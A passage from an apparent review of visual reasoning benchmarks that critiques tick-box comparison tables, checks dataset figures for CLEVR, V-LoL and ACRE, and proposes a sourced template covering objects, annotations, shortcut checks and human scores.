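CLEVR's tick under "Relation" is correct, since many of its questions include relations such as "behind" and "left of". But Johnson and colleagues found that a model can answer some of these questions without working out the relation. For example, one question is about a purple cube in front of a yellow metal sphere. Only one purple cube is in the front half of the image, so a model that looks there can ignore the sphere.

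The CLEVR paper tests whether a question requires its spatial relation by changing the meaning of that relation in the question's program. Under the new meaning, "in front of the sphere" covers everything in the front half of the image, wherever the sphere is. If the program still gives the same answer, the question doesn't require the relation. With such questions removed, the paper's best model did significantly worse at naming attributes, and no model did better at counting than a network that saw only the question.

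A question that seems to need many reasoning steps may need only a few. Johnson and colleagues shortened each question's program as far as possible without changing its answer. Models made more errors when the shortened program was longer, but the length of the original program made no difference.

One tick can also cover tasks of very different difficulty. The best model in 2016 scored 93% on CLEVR's attribute questions with one spatial relation and 78% on those with one same-attribute relation, such as "the same colour as". A table could instead give the share of questions that require a relation and the kinds of relation involved.

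### Checking the numbers

Helff and colleagues also compare how many different images each dataset can produce, giving 48 object permutations for ACRE and 22,000 combinations for a V-LoL image with one car. The 22,000 must be too high, since only the 2,200 in their datasheet fits their total of 23.4 trillion trains.

The list of car features leads to the same conclusion. Multiplying five colours, two lengths, two walls, five roofs, two axle counts, four load counts and seven load types (including "none") gives 5,600 combinations. Even this is too high, because some are impossible, such as a car with three loads of type "none".

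A more careful count starts with the 100 combinations of colour, wall, roof and axles. A short car can be empty or carry one or two loads of the same kind, and there are six kinds, which makes 13 possibilities. A long car can carry up to three, which makes 19. That gives at most 100 × (13 + 19) = 3,200 cars. In Michalski's original trains, each length of car could carry only four kinds of load, which gives 9 + 13 = 22 possibilities and exactly 2,200 cars. Helff and colleagues may have arrived at 2,200 this way, and the 22,000 is probably a slip.

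The comparison with ACRE also mixes units, because 48 is the number of different objects and 22,000 is meant to be a number of images. Zhang and colleagues put five to eight different objects in each ACRE problem. There are 1,712,304 ways to choose five objects out of 48, and about 465 million ways to choose between five and eight. These totals don't include differences in where the objects stand or which of them light up the machine.

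| What is compared | ACRE | V-LoL |
|---|---|---|
| One object or one car | 48 | 2,200 |
| The objects in one problem, or one train | About 465 million | About 23.4 trillion |

V-LoL still has more combinations in both rows, as Helff and colleagues concluded, but for single objects the ratio falls from about 460 to about 46.

Helff and colleagues also describe the scenes in CURI, ACRE and PTR as simple geometric structures with less visual complexity than V-LoL. The description fits CURI and ACRE, which use CLEVR's cubes, spheres and cylinders. But PTR's scenes contain furniture from more than 10,000 3D models, in front of walls with random textures, while V-LoL makes all its trains from one locomotive and a fixed set of car features. Helff and colleagues give no measure of visual complexity that ranks PTR below V-LoL.

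Some surveys also contain errors. *VQA and Visual Reasoning* (2022) lists 864,968 questions for CLEVR, whereas Johnson and colleagues report 999,968. The difference of 135,000 is exactly what results from writing the number of test questions as 14,988 instead of 149,988. A missing digit is the likely cause, since the 15,000 test images have about ten questions each, or about 150,000 in total. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* describes CLEVR as having millions of question–answer pairs and includes "closest" among its relations. CLEVR has just under a million questions, and its spatial relations are left, right, in front and behind.

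A reader can catch any of these errors by looking up the figure in the paper that introduced the dataset, so a comparison table should give the source of each entry.

### A table with quantities and sources

The template below replaces ticks with numbers or short descriptions. Each heading has a definition, so two people filling in the same cell should write nearly the same thing.

| Heading | What to enter |
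|---|---|
| Images | Flat, rendered or photographed, and how many |
| Objects per scene | The range in training scenes and the range in test scenes |
| Parts | The parts that the annotations label |
| Annotations | Every kind of record that comes with an image |
| Task | Stated question or inferred rule |
| Use of numbers | Counting, comparing counts, adding or subtracting |
| What users can write | The rules or questions that a user can add |
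| Test items | How many, and how many images they share |
| Shifted test | How a published test departs from the training data |
| Shortcut check | A score without the image, or a test on which shortcuts fail |
| Human score | People's accuracy on the test items |

In the completed table, the first row gives the source for each column, and a cell names its own source if it comes from somewhere else. A dash means the entry still needs a source. Two of RAVEN's figures are marked "to check" because they are second-hand and should be confirmed in RAVEN's own paper.

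| | CLEVR | RAVEN | PTR | Kandinsky Patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Johnson and colleagues | *Trends in Integration of Vision and Language Research* | Hong and colleagues | Müller and Holzinger |
| Images | Rendered, 100,000 | Flat, according to Hong and colleagues; 1,120,000 | Rendered, about 70,000 | Flat, any number |
| Objects per scene | 3–10 in training and testing | – | 3–6 in training and testing | Any number; 4 in the worked example |
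| Parts | None | – | Legs, doors, wheels and others | None labelled |
| Annotations | Shape, size, colour, material, position; question programs | – | Attributes, masks, depth, camera, part geometry, stability; question programs | The true statement |
| Task | Stated question | Inferred rule | Stated question | Inferred rule |
| Use of numbers | Counts, compares | – | Counts, compares, adds, subtracts | Counts and compares in an example statement |
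| What users can write | New question families | – | – | The statement that defines a pattern |
| Test items | 149,988 questions on 15,000 images | 14,000 problems, to check | About 100,000 questions on about 10,000 images | No standard set |
| Shifted test | Cubes and cylinders swap colours | – | Two new kinds of furniture | – |
| Shortcut check | 42% on counting and 60% on existence questions, from the question alone | – | 33.5% from the most common answer | False figures that fit a simple wrong rule |
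| Human score | – | 84.4%, to check | 84.8% | – |

The "Shortcut check" row affects how to read the other scores. The best model that Johnson and colleagues tested got 52% of CLEVR's counting questions right, 10 points more than a network that saw only the question. The answers range from zero to ten, but that network got 42% because some numbers are right more often than others. Johnson and colleagues couldn't fully even out the answers, since a scene has at most ten objects and most questions are about only some of them.

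On questions about whether an object exists, the network that saw only the question scored 60%, although "yes" and "no" are equally common. Johnson and colleagues suspect that the answer is more often "no" when the description is longer. A "large red cube" is less likely to be in a scene than a "red cube", so a model can get some of these questions right from the length of the description.

Kandinsky Patterns have no question to show on its own, so they need a different check for shortcuts. In Müller and Holzinger's challenges, some of the figures that break the rule are random, with about the same number of objects as the correct ones. Others fit a simpler rule that a model might have learned by mistake. A model that classifies the random figures correctly but fails on the others has probably learned the simpler rule. Papers that use Kandinsky Patterns should report scores for these two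 groups separately.

The dashes mark the values a researcher should look up or measure next. RAVEN has the most dashes, and its paper should supply several of the missing values. CLEVR's human score should also be easy to add. Johnson and colleagues had three online workers answer each of 5,500 randomly chosen test questions and took the majority answer. A sample of that size determines the score to within 1.3 points. The human score for Kandinsky Patterns is harder to fill in because it would differ for each pattern. People would probably find "all the circles are red" much easier than the rule about big shapes made of small ones.

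The template would also change V-LoL's own entry. "Objects per scene" would be "two to four cars in training, up to seven in testing", which is more informative than a tick. "Use of numbers" would be "counts and compares, except under Theory X". The human score would be a dash, since Helff and colleagues list tests with people as future work.
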